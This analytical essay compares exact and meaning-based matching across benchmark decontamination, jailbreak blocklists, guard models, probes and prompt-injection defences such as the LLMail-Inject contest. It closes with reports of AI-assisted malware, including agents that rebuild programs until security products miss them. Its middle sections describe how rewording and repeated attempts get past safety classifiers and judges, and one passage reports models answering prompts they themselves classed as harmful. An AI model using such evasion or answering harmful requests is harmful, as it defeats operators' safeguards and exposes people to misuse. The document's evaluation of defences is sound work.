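Many developers still rely on text overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report by the K2 Team on six open models, describes a check that looks for runs of eight tokens shared by a training document and a test question. The software extends each match token by token, then scores the overlap, giving rare runs more weight than common ones. It removes the whole document if the score is at least 0.85.

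The K2 Team's check removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. About 172,000 of the matches were nearly exact, and 84.6% came from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Such a simple check is worth running because it finds many real copies with little effort. But the K2 Team acknowledges that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions. These are most likely to appear in synthetic text, and the team's models learned from about 10 trillion tokens of it. In the public web collections the team used, about three quarters of the tokens were machine-made rephrasings, translations, and questions with answers.

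One remedy is to run the exact check before the text is rewritten. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of English web text translated into 36 languages. A text check can miss a translated test question, so the developers looked for n-gram matches in the English originals. They did this only for an experiment and did not decontaminate the collection they released. In the experiment, models trained with and without the flagged documents performed about equally well. The approach requires access to the originals, which a developer who downloads finished synthetic data may not have.

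Normalisation helps most when the language is formal. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a model that writes mathematical proofs, describes a search for copies of theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The search software deletes each theorem's proof and comments, replaces its name with a neutral one and looks for an exact match of what remains. It confirms a match automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, since unrelated theorems can share a short statement. This catches renamed theorems but misses those that state the same fact in another form.

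*IndustryLLM* (2026) presents a model for industrial purchasing. Its developers filtered the training data by n-grams but accept that paraphrases may remain. They also used the model's errors on their main benchmark to choose new training data. For both reasons, they call the benchmark a diagnostic tool for development, not a strictly blind test.

The most thorough recent pipeline is described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models. It compares post-training data with 30 benchmarks using both n-grams and embeddings, then passes the most likely matches to a judge. The developers tested it on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including copies with typing errors, paraphrases, translations and abstract restatements. The judge recognised 87.5% of the versions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other. It wrongly flagged only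 one of a similar number of unrelated items from the same fields.

On the real data, the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. The judge flagged about 3% of the pairs it checked. If each removed sample came from one pair, it checked roughly 690,000 pairs, and one false alarm per 10,000 pairs would mean about 70 wrong removals, which is acceptable for a check that can find paraphrases.

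### Exact search across the web

Exact search is most useful on amounts of text too large for a judge to read. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text. It sorts every position in the text by the characters that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a string next to each other, so a search only has to narrow down one range, however long the text is. The compressed index is 44% the size of the text, and counting a string's occurrences takes from under a second to about 25 seconds.

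To check a benchmark, the software cuts each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and looks up every string. Xu and colleagues call a question dirty if at least 80% of its strings occur somewhere in the text, and suspicious if 20% to 80% do.

In one 17-terabyte web collection, 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, were dirty. The figure for SQuAD, a reading test, was 40.1%, but that search looked for the reading passages, which come from Wikipedia, rather than the questions. Only 0.2% of GSM8K was dirty in this collection, compared with 5.5% in a web crawl from early 2025. A language model judge classed only 1% to 3% of the dirty entries as false alarms, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

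Xu and colleagues note that their search requires an exact match, including capital letters. The ducks question yields 43 strings. If the only copy online replaced the word "sells", 10 of them would no longer match, and the score would drop from 100% to 77%, changing the question from dirty to suspicious. If only the reworded version about Janet's morning meal were online, the score would be zero and the question would count as clean. The dirty rates are therefore reliable as a minimum, but they don't measure paraphrases.

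### Four checks on the same data

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is a report from Cisco's Foundation AI group on a model for cybersecurity work. The researchers applied four checks to the same public datasets. The table shows the percentage of each benchmark that the checks found in the training data, including two parts of CTIBench, a set of tests on cyber threats.

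| Training data | Benchmark | Exact match | 8-gram overlap | Embeddings | Embeddings and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 0 | 0.15 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.8 | 42.8 | 99.8 | 91.0 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-MCQA | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13.5 | 10.2 |

The disclosed sources of Open-Platypus and Primus-Reasoning include questions from these benchmarks, so the last three rows are known leaks. All four checks found these leaks, but to different degrees. On CTIBench-MCQA, exact matching found more than twice as much as the embedding check, because the embedding check ignores pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and leaves them to exact matching. The low n-gram figure for MATH is odd, since a word-for-word copy shares every run of words with the original.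 It probably comes from how the software splits texts or handles short questions.

In Tülu 3, the text checks found none of HumanEval's 164 problems, the embeddings found all of them, and the judge confirmed 76. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe the judge as checking only a subset of the matches, so 76 may be too low. Without human labels for these pairs, we can't tell which figure is most accurate, but 164 is almost certainly too high. Texts on security tend to have similar embeddings because they share so much vocabulary. One example in the report pairs the question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" with a request for an article on checking user input.

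An n-gram check can also match two different questions because their wording overlaps. One check matched a test question about whether a certain crane could lift Mount Everest with a training question about the same crane and Mount Emei. The answer to both is no, so a model that had memorised the training question would also get the test question right.

### Canary strings

Benchmark creators can make copies easier to find with exact matching by putting a canary string, a long and unique string of characters, in every file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with a canary string in each task. Some later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own strings so that a single filter would catch them too.

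The string can also be used to test a finished model, which could hardly produce it without having seen it in training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, reports that several models can produce it, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Either the filtering failed for these models or their developers never did it.

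A model that can reproduce the canary string was not necessarily trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about benchmarks. The evidence about GPT-4 is stronger. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which the base model perfectly reproduced large parts of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks.

Google removes documents that contain the text of benchmark questions and doesn't filter by canary strings. In a comment on the GreaterWrong post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini called this the stronger method because it also catches questions copied without the string. The post argues that this method misses benchmarks Google didn't think to include. A canary filter could catch those if the string is still in the document.

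*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and act on them, so they don't stop a developer who wants a higher score. They also fail when someone copies a question without the string. A language model that rewords a test question for a new training set would probably leave out the string, and the reworded question would then pass both Google's filter and a canary filter.

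## Tests of jailbreak blocklists and safety classifiers

Someone who writes a jailbreak prompt can see that one version failed and try another, whereas a leaked test question doesn't change when a filter catches it. The simplest defence is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or whole prompts that a service won't accept or return. Tests show that many safety classifiers also depend heavily on wording, although they are supposed to judge what a prompt or response means and so should cope better with rewording.

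### What deployed word filters match

AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models. The filter checks prompts and responses for exact matches. Customers can list up to 10,000 words or phrases, each at most three words long, and can turn on a list of swear words that AWS updates. AWS suggests using the filter for offensive language and the names of products and competitors.

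Three words are usually too few to identify a request. The entry "Janet's ducks lay" would match the original ducks question but not a version that replaces "lay" with "produce". The shorter entry "Janet's ducks" would match both, along with any other text that mentions Janet's ducks.

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar feature, with entries of up to 128 characters. The example list in its documentation contains "bleed" and "blood", and the example text is a threat to beat someone until they bleed. The same list would also flag a question about gums that bleed, and would miss a threat that contained neither word. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes a more flexible list, in which an entry can also be a regular expression, a pattern that matches many strings, like a malware signature with wildcards.

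Both companies offer these lists to screen out particular terms. Microsoft says the AI classifiers that run alongside its lists are enough for most moderation.

### Jailbreaks that people shared in 2023

The early history of jailbreaks shows why listing known prompts doesn't work well. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, taken from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the average for the other prompts.

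Many of the jailbreaks were edited copies of each other, so comparing their text was enough to sort them into 131 groups. However, a blocklist can only include prompts that its maintainers have seen. Jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to spread from Reddit or Discord to the websites. One group took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found that its users had asked each other to avoid detection by not posting the prompts publicly.

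After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. They took this as a sign of an undisclosed safeguard. The most effective jailbreaks still succeeded 48% of the time. This rose to 86% after the researchers changed a tenth of the words, so the safeguard, whatever it was, depended partly on wording.

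Shen and colleagues also embedded each prompt and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories. The ordinary prompts ask ChatGPT to play a character, which is also a common way to disguise a forbidden request. They conclude that semantic methods will have difficulty telling jailbreaks from these ordinary prompts.

The map is only weak evidence for this. It reduces 384 numbers per prompt to two, so prompts that overlap on the map could be far apart in the full embedding. The study also didn't train a detector or measure false positives. Still, a harmless role-play and a jailbreak can use the same fictional frame, and a detector that has learned to recognise the frame will flag both unless it also accounts for what the prompt asks for.

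### Learning from a few attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that no defence will stop every jailbreak, so they propose that developers watch for new attacks and update their defences quickly. After the developer sees a few successful attacks, a language model writes many imitations that disguise other harmful requests in the same way. The developer then uses the originals and the imitations to update the defence.

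The researchers tested this on six attack strategies. For each one, they prepared new attacks of the kind that the defence had seen and attacks of an unseen variant, which changed or added some part of the strategy. A Llama model attempted 1,000 imitations per strategy. They compared four detectors:

- *patterns*: a model writes a regular expression for each known attack, and tries again if the expression also matches a harmless prompt;
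- *embeddings*: a simple statistical classifier learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts;
- *few-shot*: a guard model sees the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt before it gives a verdict;
- *fine-tuning*: the guard model trains further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

They also tested a fifth defence, which adds a reminder to the user's prompt and doesn't detect anything.

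Given one example of each attack strategy, patterns and fine-tuning both made seen variants at least 15 times less likely to succeed. Patterns and embeddings got much worse on unseen variants, while the two methods that used a guard model declined less. Fine-tuning did best, reducing the success rate by 99.6% for seen variants and 93.6% for unseen ones.

The patterns are a form of exact matching, so their weakness on unseen variants is expected. Their success on seen variants shows that a model can write useful signatures for jailbreaks from very few examples. The embedding result shows that semantic methods don't necessarily handle new variants well. The classifier may have learned to recognise the disguises in its training data instead of the harmful requests inside them.

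Without the imitations, an average of 12% of attacks got past the fine-tuned guard model, counting seen and unseen variants together. With the full number of imitations, this fell to 1.3%. Attack success rates against the pattern and embedding defenses fell by only about half. Many of the imitations were poor, and some no longer contained a harmful request, but adding more still helped.

All the defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though fine-tuning added very few refusals. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from which software had removed inappropriate content. The defences had used other WildChat prompts as examples of harmless text, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped fine-tuning. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the defences handle harmless prompts that look like attacks,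 such as the role-plays that Shen and colleagues found.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful response after sending it, so at least one user will already have received it. They consider the approach better suited to misuse in which a single response does little damage. They also warn that attackers who know how a defence learns may find ways around it, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

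### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest that tested updated defences against people trying to beat them. The contest was about prompt injection, which resembles jailbreaking except that the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email.

Contestants sent emails to a simulated AI assistant that could read an inbox and send messages. The simulated user only asked for a summary or an answer to a question. An attack succeeded if the assistant read the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. Contestants knew which defences they faced and received feedback on each attempt. Altogether, 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases, the first from December 2024 to February 2025 and the second in March and April 2025.

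Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded. The assistant tried to send a message in response to 19% of the emails that the detectors flagged, but only 4% of those they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off for the attacker between avoiding detection and getting the assistant to act.

The table compares three detectors from the first phase. The text classifier is Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a commercial product. TaskTracker measures how a language model's internal activations change when the model reads the email. The LLM judge is a language model instructed to look for injected commands.

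| Detector | Attacks caught in a later rerun | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |

The rerun used the 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant try to send a message. The share of teams covers one of the contest's four levels, where the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to send out a figure from another email.

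The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that tried this level got past it. Most of the emails in the rerun came from levels with other defences, so they weren't written to evade the judge. Each team could also keep trying and needed only one success. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined person will get through.

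Some of the detectors also wrongly flagged ordinary email. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran them on 1,000 messages from the American company Enron, which are full of instructions such as requests to send a report. The judge flagged 5.0%, two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the text classifier flagged none.

### The Conformal Blocklist

Before the second phase, the organisers used the attacks from the first to improve their defences. For example, they had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions using attacks that had fooled the judge. They also added a new detector, the Conformal Blocklist, to stop contestants from reusing or paraphrasing successful attacks.

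An ordinary blocklist of embeddings has a single threshold. It blocks a new sentence if the distance between its embedding and that of any listed sentence is below this threshold. But the paraphrases of some sentences are much further apart than those of others, so no single threshold suits them all. The Conformal Blocklist sets a threshold for each listed sentence *s*:

1. A paraphrasing engine, which was GPT-4o mini in the contest, writes *k* paraphrases of *s*.
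2. An embedding model turns *s* and its paraphrases into embeddings, and the software measures the distance from *s* to each paraphrase.
3. The operator chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of missing a new paraphrase. The threshold θₛ is the distance in position ⌈(1 − α)(k + 1)⌉ when the *k* distances are in order from smallest to largest. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. The software blocks a new sentence if its distance from *s* is at most θₛ, for any *s* on the list.

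Suppose the listed sentence is "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", the engine generates nine paraphrases, and α is 0.1. Then (1 − 0.1) × 10 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest distance, which is the largest. If this distance is 0.20, the software will block a new paraphrase at a distance of 0.15 but miss one at 0.25.

The guarantee is that the software will miss a new paraphrase from the same engine with a probability of at most α. In the example, the new paraphrase and the nine old ones are ten random outputs of one engine, so the new one has a 1 in 10 chance of being the furthest from the original. This probability is an average over all the sets of nine paraphrases that the engine might have written. If the nine happened to be very close to the original, the threshold would be too small and the software would miss more than a tenth of new paraphrases.

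The contest used the largest distance as the threshold for each sentence, which blocks the most. By the same reasoning, the probability of a miss is then at most 1/(k + 1). The paper's appendix calls this setting α = 1 and reverses the inequality in step 4, but both are probably errors because they contradict the paper's definitions.

Abdelnabi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the blocklist or who write in some other way. A person or a different language model may produce wordings that GPT-4o mini never would. Even someone who uses the same engine can generate many paraphrases and pick one that gets through, which is then no longer a random output. The malware detectors that are provably complete only for a stated list of transformations have the same limit.

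The guarantee also does not limit false positives. A harmless sentence close to a listed attack gets blocked, and using the largest distance as the threshold makes this more likely. GPT-4o mini failed to paraphrase some of the attack sentences, so the organisers gave these a common threshold calculated from the distances for all the others. At the contest's setting, this threshold would be the largest distance for any sentence on the list, so these entries would block the widest range of harmless text.

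The contest produced no result for the blocklist alone. In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. But the organisers had also introduced a new text classifier, newer models for TaskTracker, new instructions for the judge and the assistant, and a step that removed special characters from emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these changes.

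The blocklist may have made the attacks harder to detect by forcing contestants to invent new ones. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the first phase's attacks but only 42.5% of the second's, and the judge's rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%. The other new defences could also have caused these drops. Abdelnabi and colleagues have released the blocklist, so other researchers could measure how many attacks and ordinary emails it blocks by itself.

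### Guard models and paraphrased responses

A guard model that classifies responses by meaning should give every paraphrase of a response the same label. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this in *Guarding the Meaning* with six open guard models from Meta, IBM and Google. Each model scores how likely a response is to be safe, from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. In one example, the harmless refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while another harmless refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", scored 0.41.

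For the main test, a small language model paraphrased a set of responses and discarded any paraphrases it classified as changing the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos then counted the responses for which at least one paraphrase got a different verdict from the original. This happened to fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard model had scored as clearly safe (0.75 or above), and to between 36% and 75% of those it had scored as clearly unsafe (0.25 or below), depending on the model.

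The second result is more worrying because it means rewording can turn a confident "unsafe" into "safe". But the exact percentages are unreliable. In a separate test, the model that checked the paraphrases was right about just over 90% of the pairs it rated as very similar. If one accepted paraphrase in ten had changed the meaning, a set of ten would contain at least one such error about 65% of the time, and a single error can change the verdict. Some groups also seem to have been very small. For example, rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% would fit groups of only two, five and four responses.

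Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When the target was the average of the original scores, the models became more consistent, partly because they labelled almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A more cautious target, which was usually closer to the lower scores, reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81% and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six models.

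A consistent guard model can still be wrong. After this training, the smaller of Google's two models changed its verdict in 6.5% of cases, down from 35.0%, but its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%.

The improvement also carried over only partly to styles the models hadn't trained on, such as legal language and pirate talk. In these styles, the larger models from Meta and IBM changed their verdicts on fewer clearly unsafe responses than before. But the share of clearly safe responses whose verdict changed rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Meta's model and from 18.9% to 26.9% for IBM's, so both would raise more false alarms about harmless text in an unusual style.

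### Probes that learned phrasing

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations instead of the text. If the model represents harmfulness internally, a probe might detect harmful prompts however they are worded. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from seven models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On two other collections of harmful prompts, they detected between 0% and 43%, and probes on larger models did no better than those on small ones.

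To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

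These experiments are good evidence that the probes reacted to phrasing and vocabulary, but they don't show that a model's activations contain no information about harm. Wang and colleagues took the harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, and a classifier that only counted short runs of words could tell the two apart with 84% to 100% accuracy, so the probes could do well in training without learning anything about harm. Training on harmless prompts with the same phrasing as the harmful ones might have produced better probes. TaskTracker, a probe for detecting a change of task, caught most of the attacks in both phases of the email contest.

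### Products that missed plain requests

Some commercial and open-source safety tools missed harmful requests even when nobody had disguised them. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested specialised tools on about 30 plainly harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, such as malware, fraud and privacy. They also asked general language models whether each prompt was harmful. The table shows the percentage of prompts each system caught, averaged over the categories.

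| System | Average | Worst category | Best category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| LangKit | 23 | 0 | 53 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63 | 43 | 87 |
| Lakera Guard | 67 | 43 | 90 |
| NeMo | 86 | 27 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 30 | 100 |

NeMo, the best of the specialised tools, works by giving detailed instructions to GPT-3.5, so it too relies on a general language model. NeMo, Claude and GPT-4 all did worst on requests for expert advice, where people may well disagree about what is harmful.

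The lowest scores partly reflect what the tools were built to detect. Meta trained Prompt Guard to recognise jailbreaks and injected instructions, so it isn't designed to catch harmful requests that are stated plainly. A customer who bought such a tool as a general safety filter would be badly protected.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they can identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it classified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Having the same model classify each request before answering would have been an effective filter for these prompts.

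### At least one filter

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (December 2025), Xin, Chen and colleagues report more favourable results. They point out that most jailbreak research tests a model without the filters a real service would add. They ran ten published attack methods with 417 harmful requests and applied several filters to the prompts and, where possible, the responses. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter.

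These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Prompt Guard caught almost all the disguised prompts in most of these tests, although Mariaccia and colleagues found that it missed about 95% of plain requests. It seems to be good at recognising disguises but poor at recognising harm, so it would work best alongside a filter that is good at recognising harm.

Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter flags it is also generous, because an operator doesn't know in advance which filter that will be. For one attack on the model Mistral 7B, Prompt Guard let almost nothing through, OpenAI's moderation service let through 37%, and InjecGuard let through 57%. An operator could run all the filters and block anything that any of them flags, but their false alarms would add up. In the email contest, the detectors together flagged 10% of the Enron messages, about twice as many as the judge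 alone.

Filtering responses as well as prompts caught more attacks. In the same attack on Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama Guard caught 67% of the prompts and 81% of the responses, and 13% of the attempts got past both checks. This supports the idea that a filter can detect an attack from the harmful answer even when it misses the prompt.

Most of the ten methods were designed to beat the model, not the filters, so the detection rates may not hold for attackers who know about the filters. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks avoided detection but became less effective, as did the emails that got past the detectors in the contest.

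### Results from 2026

Specialised tools have since improved. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised tools and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of plainly harmful content, with similarly few false alarms, and the specialised tools were typically about five times faster. General models were still mostly better at detecting jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median rate of false alarms. However, the most advanced commercial ones cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. Two specialised detectors performed best on prompt injection.

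The study avoids some problems of earlier tests. A language model had written some of the prompts, and a detector might have recognised that model's style instead of the harmful content, so Waibl and colleagues had these prompts paraphrased. They also disguised 100 harmless requests in the same ways as the harmful ones, which can reveal whether a filter flags every disguised request.

The results probably still overstate how well the systems would do in practice. The test of plain requests included only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, whereas real users also ask about borderline subjects. The jailbreak test left out attacks refined against a particular model, and nobody revised a prompt after a system had caught it. In the email contest, people who could revise their prompts this way beat a judge that caught more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks.

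The study also left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, one of the most prominent sets of filters. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that a model writes from a set of plain-language rules. The company runs them around its own models and doesn't offer them separately, so outsiders can't test them the way they test other products. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't include the classifiers in their comparison either, though they noted that Anthropic had reported strong results from its internal evaluations.

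## Reports of AI-rewritten malware from real attacks

In the laboratory, a language model wrote 200 working versions of one malicious program for about a dollar each. Evidence that attackers do something similar comes from case reports, in which a company describes one attack or group, and from telemetry, the records that security products send back from customers' computers.

A case report can establish that something happened, but seldom how often. Telemetry provides counts, but only of what the products detected. If 1,000 rewritten programs reach a company's customers and its products catch 900, the company's records will show 900 programs and no misses unless somebody finds the other 100 another way.

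Investigators also have to recognise that AI played a part. They usually infer this from traces in the code, such as long explanatory comments, or from an AI company's logs. They will attribute malware without such traces to human authors, so the published counts could be far too low. But some counts are too high because they include any malware that uses the name of an AI product.

### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

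Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a script designed to rewrite itself. It contacts Google's Gemini model over the internet and requests new code that antivirus programs won't recognise. One variant prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole script every hour. If this worked, the script would be metamorphic without needing a mutation engine, because the model would do the rewriting.

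Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025, when it was apparently still in development or testing. Its developer had switched off the function meant to update the script, although the script still saved Gemini's answers to a log file. The script also limited how often it could contact Gemini. The analysts classed it as experimental and concluded that it couldn't compromise a victim's computer or network. Google then disabled the assets behind it.

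The script also contains text that a signature can match. It carries an API key, a kind of password, to access Gemini, and the prompt in the hourly variant instructs the model to keep this key and the rewriting instructions in every new version. The company that runs the model can also cancel the key, which stops the rewriting in every copy at once.

The same report lists five malware families that use AI in new ways, three of which attackers had used in real operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't describe any of those three as rewriting itself. One of them is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL queries a language model for commands to collect documents from a computer, then runs them. The report's summary mentions PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together, next to a statement that attackers now deploy AI-enabled malware in active operations.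 This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that self-rewriting malware was already being used in attacks.

The May update of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still calls the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental", but it describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. A model had padded both with harmless-looking code unrelated to their purpose. LONGSTREAM contains 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model left comments identifying blocks of code that the program doesn't use.

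AI changed the form of the malware used in these real attacks, although the padding was added before the attack and the programs don't rewrite themselves. A language model makes plausible padding easy to produce, but the May update has no figures on whether the padding helped the malware evade any detector.

### A group that rebuilt its malware after detection

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of AI-rewritten malware in real attacks. It covers a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links, in line with public reporting, to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had scouted, planned to attack or attacked. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, defence bodies and makers of drone parts.

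The group had automated the response to being caught:

1. AI agents monitored whether security products detected any of the group's malware.
2. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the detected program.
3. They were under instructions to keep going until nothing detected it.
4. The group then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for the next victims.

People still chose the targets. The attacker uses the model to prepare the malware, so the finished malware, unlike PROMPTFLUX, doesn't have to contact a model or contain an API key. A defender who examines it may therefore find no sign that AI was involved.

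Anthropic could see this work because the group did it with Claude, whereas a security company would normally see only the finished program. But an AI company is not well placed to know how that program performed on victims' computers. The report gives no detection rates for this case, and no details of how many versions the agents built, how long each one took or which security products they checked. The short times elsewhere in the report, such as a breach that went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, concern other groups and other stages of an attack.

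Anthropic also does not say whether the products had recognised the malware by its code or by its behaviour. This is the most important gap for a comparison of exact and semantic matching. If the agents only had to get past signatures, the case confirms in practice what the theory and experiments already suggest. It would be much worse for defenders if the agents also got past detectors that monitor a program's behaviour.

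Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a separate case from June 2026 in which an attacker's AI agents reported almost universal success against detection products, although the documented test output did not necessarily support this.

According to Anthropic, Microsoft had already described how the group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. But Anthropic seems to be the only first-hand source for the rebuilding of the malware. News coverage such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the company's account.

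Anthropic has mixed interests in reporting this case. It sells the model that the group misused, so it benefits from showing that it catches such people, and an account of how much Claude did for a spy agency can also serve as advertising. But the account is also embarrassing, so the company is unlikely to have invented it. Anthropic also states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found, so they don't show how common such rebuilding is.

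### Who pays for a new signature

Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI has shifted the burden of a new signature from the attacker to the defender. In the past, a spy group spent months building custom tools and used them until defenders wrote signatures for them. Replacing the tools took skilled people and time. Writing a signature took much less work, so defenders could slow the attacker down with little effort. If agents can rebuild a detected program by themselves, the attacker loses very little, while the defender has to find the new version, analyse it and distribute another signature.

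A simple model shows why speed matters. Let *s* be the time between the first use of a version and the arrival of a signature for it on customers' computers. Let *r* be the time the attacker then needs to produce a version that the signature doesn't match. In each cycle the attacker has a usable version for a time *s* and none for a time *r*, so

share of time with an undetected version = s / (s + r)

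If defenders need one day to release each new signature, an attacker who needs two weeks to rebuild has an undetected version 1/15 of the time, or about 7%. If the attacker's agents can rebuild in one hour, that share rises to 24/25, or 96%. Defenders would then have to release each new signature in a little over four minutes to bring it back to 7%.

These numbers are invented, since the report gives neither *s* nor *r*. Anthropic states that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", but then says more cautiously that capable attackers can now get round traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them, "at least in theory". The evidence in the report supports the more cautious claim. It shows that a group built and used such a loop, but not that the loop was faster than the defenders.

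The argument also assumes that each signature matches only one version. In the laboratory, fixed signatures matched every version of some parts of the program. A signature like that would force the agents to change more of the program to avoid detection, and *r* would rise. But the laboratory result may not apply to this attack, because the model in that experiment didn't know which fragments the signatures used. GTG-20006's agents could check each new version against real products and try again.

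Defenders can also use a model to write signatures, as Peng and colleagues did for jailbreaks. But they can't write one until they have a copy of the new version, and malware sent to only a few dozen carefully chosen people may go unnoticed for a long time. In that case, most of *s* is the time it takes to discover the malware, and writing signatures faster doesn't shorten that time.

A new signature can also find malware that is already on a computer, because rebuilding the program on the attacker's side doesn't change the copies already installed. Some of GTG-20006's programs were designed to freeze security updates on the victim's computer and keep new signatures from arriving, so the group evidently still thought signatures were worth blocking. Anthropic's wording allows for this, since it limits the argument to defenders who rely on "static detections alone", meaning checks of a file's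 fixed features.

### How much of it reaches real computers

Telemetry from security companies suggests that AI-made malware was rare in the real attacks they noticed. The best-known figure is in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them in records from customers' computers. It found 12, and the company's products had raised an alert on every one.

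The other samples were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Some of the demonstrations could never have worked as crimes, such as ransomware that demands payment to an address from which nobody can recover the money. Unit 42's figures are therefore good evidence that counting samples in public collections badly overestimates the threat.

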